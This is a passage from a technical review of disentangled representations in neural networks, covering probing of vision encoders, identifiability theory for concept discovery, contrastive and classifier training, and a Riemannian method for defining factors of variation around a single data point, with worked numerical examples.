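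At every noise level, up to ε = 0.5, the transformers still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred steps. They stayed close to that number when the noise was 5 per cent or less. With more noise, they gradually used more dimensions and predicted better. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factored representations. A more modest explanation is that the separate beliefs contain most of the useful information in very few dimensions, so learning them first is the fastest way to reduce the error. Either explanation would make factoring likely early in training on data like these.

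The effect also depends on the architecture. A small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, matched the transformer's 10 dimensions, but one twice as wide settled at about 16.

This is strong evidence that a network can separate factors without a training term that rewards it, but the setting favours separation. Each token is an exact combination of five symbols, and each process's predictive vector corresponds one to one with the probabilities of its next symbol, so the network needs all five vectors to produce its output. Shai and colleagues find it plausible that much larger models factor their activations too, but natural text has no known list of processes to check against.

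### Colour, faces and depth in vision encoders

For photographs, the experimenter has to choose which factors to look for. Lindsey and Issa (2024) point out in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* that training a network to classify objects doesn't determine what it does with the rest of the scene. It may discard the lighting or the background, keep them in subspaces that don't interfere with one another, or mix them with everything else. A successful probe for a factor shows that the network hasn't discarded it, but not whether the factor is kept separate or mixed with others.

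One way to distinguish the other two is to change one factor and see whether a prediction about another factor changes. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) does this for hue, saturation and brightness. DINO, an encoder that learns without labels by matching its outputs for different views of an image, separated the three consistently. For a vision transformer trained on class labels and for I-JEPA, which learns to predict the embeddings of hidden image regions, changing one factor substantially altered predictions of the other for most pairs. SimCLR, another encoder trained on altered copies of images, showed an asymmetry that a single score for the pair would hide. Changing brightness altered its saturation predictions, but its brightness predictions held steady when saturation changed.

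A probe can also succeed on a network with random weights, because such a network still preserves much of the information in its input. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) compares pretrained encoders with untrained copies. It also reverses the probe, measuring how much of the variation in the embedding the factors can predict. On SVG-World, a synthetic dataset, six pretrained transformers scored between 0.145 and 0.235 higher than their untrained copies on this reverse measure. They included versions of DINO and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs with labelled attributes, pretrained models reached 28 to 36 per cent of the highest attainable score, compared with 7 to 11 per cent for untrained ones.

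CLIP's reverse score on the faces was 0.192 before any adjustment for that maximum, so the labelled attributes linearly account for only about a fifth of the variation in its embeddings. The rest may reflect unlabelled factors, or labelled ones in a nonlinear form. On standard disentanglement datasets, whether pretraining seemed to help or hurt depended on how the factors were written as numbers in two of six combinations of encoder and dataset.

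A related test is to check whether an embedding is a sum of one vector per factor. If it is, the step from a blue mug to a red mug is the same as the step from a blue bowl to a red bowl. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that a classifier can handle combinations absent from its training data only if the encoder's embeddings have this additive form and the vectors for different factors are at right angles. Embeddings from CLIP, DINO and similar encoders approximately had the additive form, and encoders that fitted it better also did better on new combinations. However, this is a correlation between models, and a generally better encoder might score higher on both.

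In *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied how many directions a property occupies. They trained linear probes to predict the depth of each part of an indoor scene from frozen features, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. The probe was correct 91.6 per cent of the time for DINOv2, a later version of DINO, but only 60.3 per cent for MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. A decoder that could combine information across the whole image raised MAE's accuracy to 70.2 per cent, so MAE's features contained some depth information that the linear probe couldn't extract.

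Zhou and colleagues then ranked the directions in feature space by how strongly the probe responded to them, removed all but the top few, and reran the probe without retraining it. MAE kept over 98 per cent of its linear-probe accuracy with 32 directions, while DINOv2 needed at least 64, probably because the probe relied on finer detail in its features. When they kept the same number of random directions, or only the directions they had previously removed, accuracy fell below 18 per cent.

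The low score on the removed part is weaker evidence than it appears, because the probe gives those directions little weight and would do badly with them even if they also contained depth information. A newly trained probe might find that information there. The study did not test whether depth and other properties lie in separate subspaces, but it found that, of DINOv2's 24 layers, surface orientation was easiest to read at layer 18, depth at layer 21 and object categories at layer 24. A factor that seems poorly represented in the final embedding may therefore be clear a few layers earlier.

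The intervention changed only what the probe received, so it can't show whether the network itself uses depth. Testing this would require a steering experiment.

### From synthetic images to photographs

If pretrained encoders separate factors unevenly, one could train a model to separate them on synthetic images, where the factors are known, and then apply it to photographs. Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024), in *Transferring disentangled representations*, tried this with VAEs trained on pairs of images that differ in one factor, following the approach of Locatello and colleagues. One of their training sets was Color-dSprites, which contains simple coloured shapes of varying size, rotation and position. They tested these models on two sets of real photographs, Coil and RGBD-Objects, by training classifiers to predict each factor from either the whole embedding or only the component most closely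 tied to that factor.

| Photographs | Factor (number of values) | Whole embedding | Best single component | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGBD-Objects | Category (51) | 86.4% | 36.7% | 2.0% |
| RGBD-Objects | Camera height (4) | 63.7% | 48.6% | 25.0% |
| RGBD-Objects | Pose (263) | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Coil | Object (100) | 23.3% | 13.4% | 1.0% |
| Coil | Size (9) | 38.6% | 33.2% | 11.1% |
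| Coil | Rotation in the image plane (18) | 34.6% | 11.5% | 5.6% |
| Coil | Pose (72) | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Size transferred well, with one component predicting it nearly as well as the whole embedding. Object category was easy to read from the whole embedding but was spread over several components. Accuracy on pose, meaning how far the object had turned on a turntable, was close to chance in both sets, and the flat training shapes contain no turns of that kind. Dapueto and colleagues also tried Shapes3D, which has a simple form of three-dimensional rotation, but pose accuracy on Coil stayed at 1.5 per cent.

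Further training on the photographs, without factor labels, usually improved the classifiers that used the whole embedding. It did much less to gather a factor into one component. On Coil, for example, accuracy in identifying the object rose by 20.9 percentage points with the whole embedding and by 0.1 with the single component.

Combining the two approaches involves a similar trade-off. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) learns a ten-dimensional disentangled representation from the features of a pretrained DINO encoder. On one dataset, whose images often contain several cells, classification was less accurate with this representation than with the original features. This is probably because the images vary in more ways than the chosen factors cover, and a representation designed around known factors may not capture the others.

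## What can be recovered from a frozen encoder if one still assumes how the data were generated?

Between fitting a generative model and doing without one there is a middle position. Researchers assume that some unknown process generated the data from latents, but they neither train this process nor invert it. Write g for the process, which turns a vector of latents z into an image, and f for the frozen encoder. The encoder only has to preserve the latents linearly:

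f(g(z)) = Dz,

where D is an unknown invertible matrix. Suppose an encoder of the two-pixel photographs outputs ℓ + r and ℓ − r. Half the sum of the outputs is the lamp's brightness and half their difference is the paint. Anyone who knows D can read off both factors, so the problem is to undo D without labels.

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, posed this problem for concept discovery, the search for directions in an embedding space that match properties a person could name. In their opening example, a classifier mistakes a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. A concept-based explanation attributes the mistake to darkness, because most jack-o'-lanterns in the data have dark backgrounds. This explanation would be misleading if the "darkness" direction also contained some other property. They therefore want methods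 that are guaranteed to return a matrix M such that Mf(g(z)) equals z, up to the order and scale of the entries.

### When the latents are independent

The encoder has already undone the nonlinear part of g, which leaves the linear unmixing problem, with D in place of the mixing matrix. Leemann and colleagues apply two classical results to this problem. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the latents, up to order and sign, if they are uncorrelated with unequal variances and D is orthonormal, meaning that it encodes them along perpendicular directions of unit length. ICA allows any invertible D, but the latents must be independent and at most one may be Gaussian.

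PCA and ICA give different results for an encoder that outputs ℓ + r and r. Brightening the lamp (ℓ) moves the embedding along (1, 0), and changing the paint (r) moves it along (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart. PCA's directions are always orthogonal, so at least one of them must mix the two factors, while ICA still recovers both directions.

Neither method has a guarantee for correlated latents, such as the wing and head colours of birds.

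### When the latents are dependent

For dependent latents, Leemann et al. use two criteria based on how each latent affects the pixels. The first, disjoint mechanisms, requires that no two latents affect the same pixel of an image, though the affected pixels may differ from image to image. The second, independent mechanisms, requires only that the columns of the generator's Jacobian be orthogonal. Matthes et al. and Gresele et al. impose similar conditions on generators, but here we have no generator, only the encoder's Jacobian, whose rows are the gradients of its outputs with respect to the pixels.

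Leemann and colleagues get from one Jacobian to the other by assuming that the encoder is "faithful". A faithful encoder preserves the latents linearly and is "lazy", meaning it doesn't respond to small pixel changes that no change in the latents could produce.

A three-pixel photograph shows how laziness constrains an encoder. The mug's shade m sets the first pixel and the wall's shade w sets the other two, with the third getting twice as much light as the second, so g(m, w) = (m, w, 2w). The columns of the generator's Jacobian are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 2). If an encoder returns m and w exactly, then by the chain rule the gradient of its output for w must have dot product 0 with the first column and 1 with the second. Many gradients qualify, including (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5), because either wall pixel is enough to work out w. A lazy encoder must also ignore the change (0, 2, −1), which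 raises one wall pixel and lowers the other, because no change of shade has this effect. The only gradient that meets all three conditions is (0, 0.2, 0.4), which is a multiple of the generator's column (0, 1, 2).

The same argument works whenever the columns of the generator's Jacobian are orthogonal. Both criteria ensure this, since columns that share no pixel are orthogonal. If a faithful encoder outputs the latents themselves, up to order and scale, each of its gradients is then a multiple of the matching column. The encoder's gradients are therefore orthogonal, and they are also disjoint if the generator's columns are.

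A real encoder also mixes the latents. If the outputs are m + w and m − w, their gradients are (1, 0.2, 0.4) and (1, −0.2, −0.4), and both respond to every pixel. Half the sum and half the difference have gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.2, 0.4), which share no pixel. Any other pair of combinations would overlap somewhere, unless it only reorders or rescales these two. We can therefore find M by finding combinations whose gradients don't overlap. If the assumptions hold exactly, a single image is enough, and the distribution of the latents doesn't matter. In practice, Leemann and colleagues use gradient descent to find the M that minimizes the average overlap over many images.

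Perpendicular gradients are less informative. If two latents shade the left and right halves of the sky equally strongly, their sum and difference also have perpendicular gradients, so perpendicularity alone doesn't distinguish the latents from these mixtures. The theorem for this criterion therefore requires two images between which each latent's gradient changes in strength by a different factor. As an object grows, the effects of its hue and size on the image grow at different rates, which violates local isometry but helps meet this condition.

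The original two-pixel photographs meet neither criterion, because the lamp lights both the mug and the wall. At lamp 1.5 and paint 0.5, the lamp's gradient is (0, 1) and the paint's is (2/3, −1/3). The blend r + ℓ/3 has gradient (2/3, 0), so a search for disjoint gradients would select this blend instead of the paint. At lamp 2 and paint 0.4, it would select r + ℓ/5. If the assumptions were true, every image would give the same answer, so differing answers show that one of the assumptions is false.

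Laziness is also a strong assumption. If we add a fourth pixel that is the same in every photograph, an encoder could respond strongly to it without changing its embedding of any real photograph, yet its gradients would overlap at that pixel. Tiny, unnatural perturbations can change an image classifier's output, which suggests that real encoders are not very lazy.

### Results on correlated data, a classifier and birds

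Leemann and colleagues built two small datasets for which they could write down faithful encoders, then scrambled the encoders' outputs with a random matrix. In one dataset, three bars change shade and a fourth moves up and down, and the bars share no pixels. Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) recovered the latents perfectly. Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) failed, as predicted, because all the gradients have the same strength. In the other dataset, a single bar changes colour, width and height in the image, so the latents share pixels. Only IMA succeeded there.

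They then trained four kinds of VAE on Shapes3D with one pair of factors correlated, and applied each method to the frozen encoders. They scored the results with DCI, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when each direction predicts one true factor. For a β-VAE with correlated floor and background colours, the embedding's own axes scored 0.497, PCA 0.263, ICA 0.574, IMA 0.617 and DMA 0.641. DMA scored best in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and correlated pair, but some of its leads were smaller than the standard errors. On photographs of a real robot arm, IMA or DMA scored best in only 7 of 12. The VAEs' reconstructions of the arm were blurry, so their embeddings may not have encoded the factors that the methods failed to recover.

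The experiment closest to an ordinary pretrained encoder used a classifier with a six-dimensional embedding and no decoder. Its eight classes depended on four binary properties of the Shapes3D images. In the table, s is the typical difference between two correlated factors on a scale from 0 to 1, so a smaller s means a stronger correlation.

| Correlation | Embedding's own axes | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
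|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.343 | 0.652 | 0.266 | 0.369 |
| s = 0.2 | 0.247 | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.333 | 0.392 |
| s = 0.15 | 0.244 | 0.376 | 0.309 | 0.302 | 0.411 |
| s = 0.1 | 0.238 | 0.238 | 0.409 | 0.295 | 0.435 |

ICA did well on uncorrelated factors because the classifier's embeddings form clusters, which are far from Gaussian. Its score halved once the factors were correlated. DMA then scored highest, but its score of about 0.4 is far below what one direction per factor would give.

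The last test used a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained to recognise 200 bird species from photographs. Nobody knows the photographs' true latents, so Leemann and colleagues compared each discovered direction with 312 annotated attributes and kept the best rank correlation. One DMA direction ran from black birds to white ones. Averaged over 30 directions, DMA scored 0.559, PCA 0.440 and ICA 0.390, while ConceptSHAP, an earlier method without a guarantee, scored 0.545. PCA's best single direction scored higher than DMA's (0.789 against 0.701). Choosing the best of 312 attributes inflates every method's score, and this test can't detect whether a direction also mixes in properties that nobody annotated.

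### Linearity around one image

Leemann and colleagues note that if one only wants explanations near a point of interest, the embedding needs to be linear in the latents only in that region. They treat this as a formality, because the proofs still hold when the sets of latents, images and embeddings are restricted. But some factors can satisfy the assumption only locally. Hue, for example, returns to its starting point, so an embedding can be linear in it only over part of the colour wheel.

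The restriction weakens IMA, which needs two images whose gradients differ in their relative strengths, because those strengths barely change in a small region. DMA needs only one image, so it doesn't have this problem.

### Can training make an encoder linear in the latents?

So far, f(g(z)) = Dz has been an assumption about a pretrained encoder. Other theoretical work derives it from the training objective.

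The first such result for a widely used method concerns contrastive learning, which trains an encoder on pairs of related images, such as two crops of one photograph. The loss is low when the embeddings of a pair are more similar to each other than to those of unrelated images. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, assume that the latents are spread evenly over a sphere, that g never maps two latent vectors to the same image, and that the second image of a pair has latents z̃ with density proportional to

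exp(κ z · z̃),

so that z̃ usually lies near z, with no preferred direction. The encoder's outputs have a fixed length.

The proof assumes unlimited unrelated images for comparison. The loss then measures how well the encoder's formula for the density of z̃ matches the true density, which has the same exponential form. If the encoder is flexible enough, the match is exact at the minimum, so the dot products between embeddings equal those between latents, up to a constant factor. A map between spheres that preserves dot products in this way can only rotate, reflect and rescale, so the encoder recovers the latents up to those changes.

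This is the linear relation that Leemann and colleagues need, but PCA and ICA can't recover the individual latents from it, because latents spread evenly over a sphere have equal variances, are not independent, and have the same distribution after any rotation. To recover individual latents, Zimmermann and colleagues instead assume that the latents fill a convex region such as a box, and that pairs become less likely as they get farther apart under a distance other than the Euclidean one. The loss uses the same distance. The encoder then recovers each latent separately, up to order, sign and scale.

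They tested this with ten latents and a random invertible network as g. When the assumptions held, a linear map from the embedding explained 99.4 per cent of the variance in the latents, compared with 67 per cent for a linear map from the raw observations. The map from the embedding still explained at least 98 per cent when they broke the assumptions about the distributions. Recovering individual latents depended more on the assumptions. The average correlation between latents and matched outputs was 98.6 per cent with a matching box and distance, but 44 to 60 per cent when the encoder's outputs were unbounded and either the true or the assumed pair distribution was a bell curve. Linear recovery also got much worse when the latents as a whole were more concentrated than the pairs, because related images were then no closer together than unrelated ones.

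*Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations* (2023) extends linear recovery (up to a shift) to other contrastive losses, uneven latent distributions and latents that remain dependent within a pair. The theorem of Zimmermann and colleagues is about the layer on which the loss acts, but in practice people often discard the last few layers of a contrastive encoder after training because earlier layers work better on other tasks.

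### Classifiers and language models

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) study classifiers in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. They assume that each class has a centre on a sphere, that the latents of its images scatter evenly around this centre, and that there are enough centres in sufficiently varied directions. They first prove that the latents can be recovered up to a linear transformation by a method that gives every training image its own label, then treat ordinary classification as a special case.

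Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, state the idea more generally. They assume that the true class probabilities are softmax(W\*z), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities and W\* is a fixed matrix, so the scores are linear in the latents. A classifier outputs softmax(Uh), where h is the embedding and U is the matrix of its last layer. If the two sets of probabilities agree for every image, the scores agree too, apart from a shift common to all classes that softmax ignores. After removing the shift,

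Uh = W\*z.

The part of the embedding that U uses must therefore be linear in z. The loss places no restriction on the rest.

The theorem covers only latents that affect the labels. If the labels were "dark mug" and "light mug" and depended only on paint, the classifier could predict them without encoding the lamp. With C classes, the labels fix at most C − 1 directions, so the 200 bird species fix at most 199 of the 512 dimensions that Leemann and colleagues searched.

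The embedding also needs enough dimensions. Let n′ be the rank of W\*, the number of independent directions in the latents that affect the labels. Zhou and Klindt prove that the best embedding with fewer than n′ dimensions is generally nonlinear. In simulations with n′ = 8, a nonlinear encoder matched the true probabilities better than a linear one at two, four and six dimensions, and both matched them almost perfectly at eight and ten.

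Next-token prediction has the same form, with tokens in place of classes. A language model's last activation plays the role of h, and if the true next-token scores were linear in some latents, the same algebra would make the visible part of that activation linear in them. However, the vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the activation has dimensions, so n′ could exceed the number of dimensions, and the theorem would then predict distortion. Text is also discrete, so no continuous, invertible g can produce it from continuous latents. And the argument doesn't cover earlier layers, where interpretability researchers do much of their work.

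A related result holds without assuming any latents. As Reizinger and colleagues recount, Roeder and others proved in 2020 that different models trained with the same kind of discriminative objective learn linearly related representations. The algebra is similar: if two models give the same probabilities, then U₁h₁ = U₂h₂ up to a common shift. We can test this on real encoders by fitting a linear map between them, and Roeder and others found such maps between models trained on different datasets. But two encoders can be linearly related even if both mix lamp with paint.

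### From linear mixtures to single latents

Zhou and Klindt give two ways to recover single latents from a linear mixture. One makes each neuron encode exactly one latent. It requires non-negative latents with a particular exponential distribution within each class, non-negative activations, a penalty on large activations, and the same number of neurons as latents. In their tests, this result held under moderate violations of several assumptions but degraded substantially when the latents could be negative.

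The other may explain why sparse autoencoders work. Suppose the labels depend on a compressed version of the latents, A\*z, with fewer dimensions than z, and at most k latents are active at once. If no two such sparse vectors have the same compressed version, the embedding determines z despite having fewer dimensions, and searching for the sparsest z consistent with the embedding will recover it. In simulations, a decoder given the true latents during training recovered them almost perfectly, but a sparse autoencoder is trained without them. When Zhou and Klindt learned the directions without labels, the correlation with the true latents was about 0.86 with one latent active at a time and fell notably as more became active. A sentence or a street scene probably involves many active latents, so this only weakly supports treating every direction of a sparse autoencoder as a latent.

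### Which assumptions can we check?

| Assumption | On a real encoder | On synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding is linear in the latents | Only for factors that we can label or edit | Yes, by changing one latent at a time |
| The encoder is lazy | Partly, if we can say which pixel changes are unnatural | Yes, using the generator's Jacobian |
| Latents affect disjoint pixels, or have perpendicular effects | Indirectly, by checking whether one M suits all images | Yes, using the generator's Jacobian |
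| The latents, pairs or labels follow the stated distributions | No | Yes, by construction |
| Training reached the lowest possible loss | No, because nobody knows the minimum | Yes, by comparison with the true probabilities |

Leemann and colleagues ran the first check on VAEs trained on Shapes3D, changing one factor at a time and recording how the embedding moved. In one model, each factor had an almost perfectly consistent direction, though the directions were not all perpendicular. In another, no method could separate shape from size, most likely because the encoder represents them nonlinearly. Someone with a renderer or a good image editor could run the same check on a large pretrained encoder, but only for factors they thought to vary.

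Zimmermann and colleagues can't compute recovery scores for natural images because the true latents are inaccessible. As a proxy, Zhou and Klindt test whether neurons with clear, selective responses in one network have close counterparts in another, as they should if the networks recover the same latents. This held for all twelve ordered pairs of four image networks and, more weakly, for three small language models. Correlations between two macaques were also positive, at 0.158 and 0.135, but neither was statistically significant. The theory predicts shared neurons, but networks could also share them because they all detect the same common visual patterns, whether or not those patterns are latents of any generating process.

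Zhou and Klindt consider the largest gap in their account to be whether a true sparse generating process exists, and suggest that this may be a philosophical question that neither data nor theory will settle. This is one reason to look for a definition of factors that doesn't mention g, as Cunningham does.

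## How can factors of variation be defined around a single data point?

Every method so far has relied on a generating process, even when nobody trains or inverts it. Riemannian ICA (RICA), the method in Cunningham's 2026 paper, defines factors of variation without one, using a probability density for the data and a rule for measuring distances between data points, which an encoder can supply. It defines these factors around one chosen data point, the base point. The name comes from Riemannian geometry, which studies spaces where the rule for measuring length can vary from place to place.

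Suppose first that we have a decoder. We encode the two-pixel photograph (0.75, 1.5) as lamp 1.5 and paint 0.5, raise the lamp and decode. As the lamp rises, the photograph moves along a curve in the pixel plane, and its embedding moves along a straight line parallel to the lamp axis. Without a decoder, we can't compute that curve directly, but we can search for a path of photographs that starts at the base point and whose embeddings lie on that line. If the encoder is locally invertible at the base point, there is exactly one such path nearby, and it shows what changes in the photograph when one component of the embedding changes. This holds even if the encoder merges photographs that are far away.

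The small numerical examples below are not in Cunningham's paper. We work them out from its definitions.

### Measuring distance through an encoder

In ordinary geometry, a small step v has squared length vᵀv. A Riemannian metric replaces this with vᵀgv, where g is a symmetric matrix that can change from point to point and gives every nonzero step a positive length. (From here on, g is a metric and no longer a generating process.)

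An encoder gives us such a matrix if we measure each step by how far it moves the embedding. If J is the encoder's Jacobian at x, a small step v moves the embedding by Jv, whose squared length is vᵀJᵀJv. So the metric is

g(x) = J(x)ᵀJ(x),

which is the pullback metric. Benfenati and Marta (2022), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations*, show that this works for whole paths too: a path between two inputs is as long under the pullback metric as its image is in the network's output space.

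At the photograph (0.75, 1.5), the encoder h(x₁, x₂) = (x₂, x₁/x₂) has a Jacobian with rows (0, 1) and (2/3, −1/3), so the pullback metric g has rows (4/9, −2/9) and (−2/9, 10/9). Under g, the lamp's arrow (0.5, 1) and the paint's arrow (1.5, 0) both have length 1 and are perpendicular, because (0.5, 1) g (1.5, 0)ᵀ = 0. The metric measures angles in the embedding, where lamp and paint have separate axes. In the pixel plane the arrows are 63 degrees apart, so they failed the conditions that required perpendicular columns.

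Rotating the embedding leaves the pullback metric unchanged, because (QJ)ᵀ(QJ) = JᵀJ for any rotation Q. A method based on the metric therefore can't favour directions for lining up with individual neurons. Stretching or shearing the embedding does change the metric, so when we use it we assume that distances in the embedding space are meaningful, and the answers depend heavily on that assumption.

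The metric at a point predicts only the effect of small steps. In *Beyond Local Linearity*, Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026) measured how small those steps have to be. They moved images in random directions by increasing amounts and divided the average squared movement of the embedding by the metric's prediction. For every trained image encoder they tested, the ratio stayed near 1 for tiny steps, then rose to a peak and eventually fell. Neither encoders with random weights nor a network that had memorised shuffled labels had a comparable peak. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause mistakes, moved the peak to steps 10 to 30 times larger.

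These results show that a step can be too large for the base point's metric to remain accurate before it is large enough to change anything we would call a factor. They don't show how far the metric remains accurate along a path that brightens a lamp, because random steps look like noise added to the picture.

### Encoders that output fewer numbers than they take in

The pullback metric of most real encoders breaks the rule that every step has a positive length. Szymkowiak and colleagues note that it is degenerate for essentially all image encoders, because these encoders output fewer numbers than an image contains. For example, if an encoder outputs only the paint value x₁/x₂, its Jacobian at (0.75, 1.5) is the single row (2/3, −1/3), which gives the lamp's arrow a length of zero. All photographs of the same mug are then at distance zero from each other, and there is no unique shortest path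 between two photographs.

One solution is to treat all inputs at distance zero from each other as a single point, as Benfenati and Marta do. In their example, a linear map sends (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃, 3x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃). Moving along (8, 1, −5) changes neither output, so each line in that direction becomes one point. For networks with smooth layers and weight matrices of full rank, they prove that the merged space is smooth. But the points of this space are no longer individual images. For the paint-only encoder, each point would be a paint value, so we couldn't ask what varies around a particular photograph.

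Cunningham keeps the individual images and blends the pullback metric with ordinary distance:

g(x) = (1 − w) · I + w · J(x)ᵀJ(x),

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. Every step now has a positive length. With w = 0.9, the lamp's arrow has length 0.35 and the paint's arrow 1.06, so changing the paint still counts for more.

Cunningham calls this a simple heuristic. Its drawback is that in any direction the encoder ignores, the blended metric is just a scaled-down pixel distance. The encoder that maps 12,288 pixel values to 512 outputs ignores at least 11,776 independent directions at every image. Any factors found among these directions reflect the data density and pixel distances, not the encoder's representation.

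### Shortest paths and normal coordinates

A metric lets us define the shortest path between two nearby points, called a geodesic. On the Earth's surface, geodesics are arcs of great circles. Under the pullback metric of h, they are the paths that h maps to straight lines, because each path in the pixel plane has the same length as its embedding.

The straight line in the embedding that raises the lamp by 0.3 and the paint by 0.2 leads from the photograph (0.75, 1.5) to (1.26, 1.8), where the lamp is 1.8 and the paint is 0.7. In the pixel plane, the path starts in the direction 0.3 · (0.5, 1) + 0.2 · (1.5, 0) = (0.45, 0.3). Adding this step to the starting pixels would give (1.2, 1.8) instead, so the shortest path in the embedding bends slightly in the pixel plane.

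The exponential map turns an initial velocity into an end point. It starts at the base point x₀ with velocity v, follows the geodesic for one unit of time, and returns the point it reaches:

exp_x₀(v) = x.

In the example, exp maps (0.45, 0.3) to (1.26, 1.8). The logarithmic map inverts exp, so log_x₀(x) is the initial velocity that leads from x₀ to x. In flat geometry, it is the difference x − x₀.

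To turn velocities into coordinates, we choose as many directions at the base point as the data have dimensions, each of length 1 and all at right angles under the metric. We make them the columns of a matrix V, so that VᵀgV = I. The normal coordinates of a nearby point x are

s = V⁻¹ log_x₀(x).

If the columns of V are the lamp's arrow and the paint's arrow, the photograph (1.26, 1.8) has normal coordinates (0.3, 0.2). The base point has coordinates (0, 0), and every straight line through the origin is a geodesic. A map of the Earth centred on the North Pole works in the same way if it shows every place at its true direction and distance from the pole. Choosing V corresponds to choosing how to turn the map, which changes the coordinates but keeps these properties.

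Cunningham proposes treating normal coordinates as latent variables that exist only around the base point. As with an invertible decoder, which works globally, each nearby photograph has exactly one set of coordinates, and we can edit by moving along one of them. Following the lamp's arrow for a distance of 0.3 leads to (0.9, 1.8), the photograph of the same mug under a brighter lamp that we obtained earlier with the decoder. Because the coordinates are invertible near the base point, we can also find their density with the change-of-variables formula.

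For an encoder with as many outputs as inputs, normal coordinates are the embedding itself, shifted so that the base point is at the origin and possibly rotated or reflected. This is no longer true when the dimensions differ. The blended metric is what we would get from an encoder that outputs √(1 − w) · x and √w · h(x) side by side. This enlarged encoder has more outputs than inputs, so its outputs usually form a curved surface, and shortest paths follow that surface. The original encoder h need not map these paths to straight lines. The picture that motivated the method is therefore exact only when the input and output dimensions are equal, which is the case for almost no pretrained encoder.

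### Independence at one point

The density of the normal coordinates near the base point, p_s, depends only on nearby data, so a distant photograph that happens to share an embedding has no effect. The coordinates are independent factors under Cunningham's general definition if p_s is a product of one-dimensional densities. For many metrics and densities, no choice of V makes p_s such a product, however small the neighbourhood.

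Cunningham therefore asks for less. As in the short proof for linear mixtures, independence would make all the mixed second derivatives of log p_s zero everywhere. Pointwise disentanglement requires this at the base point only:

∂² log p_s / ∂sᵢ ∂sⱼ = 0 at s = 0, for every i ≠ j.

In other words, the matrix of second derivatives at the origin is diagonal. The best quadratic approximation to log p_s near the base point is then a sum of separate terms, one for each coordinate, so the coordinates look independent up to second order.

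### The disentanglement tensor

To use this condition, we need to find the second derivatives of log p_s without computing p_s itself. Cunningham does this by splitting the density into two parts.

The first part is the density of the data relative to the metric's own volume:

ρ = p_x / √det g,

where p_x is the ordinary density. At the photograph (0.75, 1.5), the pixel density is about 1.11 and √det g is 2/3, so ρ is about 1.67. This equals the density of lamp and paint values, and it is the same at every photograph. Dividing by √det g undoes the decoder's spreading of bright photographs over a larger area.

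The second part comes from drawing a curved space on flat coordinates. In normal coordinates, with g_s for the metric written in them,

log p_s = log ρ + ½ log det g_s.

At the origin g_s is the identity matrix, so the last term is zero there, and so are its first derivatives. Its second derivatives equal minus one third of the Ricci curvature, written Ric, a matrix that describes how volumes differ from those in flat space. Differentiating both terms twice gives the disentanglement tensor:

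D = ∇² log ρ − ⅓ Ric.

(This D has nothing to do with the mixing matrix of the previous section.)

The first term, ∇² log ρ, is the covariant Hessian, which contains the second derivatives of log ρ along geodesics. In pixel coordinates, it is the ordinary matrix of second derivatives minus a correction that depends on the slope of log ρ and the first derivatives of the metric. We need the correction because geodesics bend in the pixel plane, and where log ρ has a slope, a bend in the path is enough to produce a second derivative.

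Data spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 illustrate the second term, because ρ is constant and so the covariant Hessian is zero. The map centred on the North Pole stretches a circle at distance r from the pole from a circumference of 2π sin r to 2πr, so the density on the map is proportional to sin r / r. The data seem to thin out away from the pole purely because of how the map is drawn. Near the pole, log(sin r / r) is approximately −r²/6, whose second derivative is −1/3 in every direction. The Ricci curvature of this sphere equals its metric, so the formula also gives −1/3.

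On a two-dimensional surface, the Ricci curvature is a multiple of the metric, so it shifts the second derivatives equally in every direction. In three or more dimensions, it can shift them more in some directions than in others. If the encoder is locally invertible and preserves the number of dimensions, the curvature is zero and D contains only the second derivatives of the log density of nearby embeddings.

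The derivation also assumes a smooth encoder, but many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Szymkowiak and colleagues point out that such a network is piecewise linear, apart from a constant shift within each piece. The metric is therefore constant around almost every input, and both the curvature and the correction for bending are zero there, although the metric may change abruptly at the edge of a piece. D then contains no information about how the encoder bends over larger distances.

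D is a tensor, so its entries follow a fixed rule when we change coordinates. If we store pixel values on a logarithmic scale and convert the density and the metric to match, D still picks out the same directions. The plain second derivatives of the log pixel density don't have this property. The blended metric weakens the guarantee because it adds ordinary distance, which differs depending on whether we measure it between raw or logarithmic pixel values.

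### Finding the directions

Once we have D at the base point, we look for a V that satisfies two conditions:

VᵀgV = I and VᵀDV = Λ,

where Λ is diagonal. The first says that the directions have length 1 and are at right angles under the metric. The second says that the mixed second derivatives vanish. Combining them gives DV = gVΛ, so each column v of V satisfies

Dv = λgv.

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. An ordinary eigenvalue problem has the identity matrix in place of g. Standard software solves both, and a solution always exists because D is symmetric and g gives every step a positive length. The whole method is then:

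1. Compute g and D at the base point.
2. Solve Dv = λgv and scale each solution so that vᵀgv = 1.
3. Use the solutions as the columns of V. Each one is a factor of variation at the base point.
4. To see what a factor does, follow the geodesic exp_x₀(tv) for small positive and negative t. To find the factors of a nearby data point x, compute V⁻¹ log_x₀(x).

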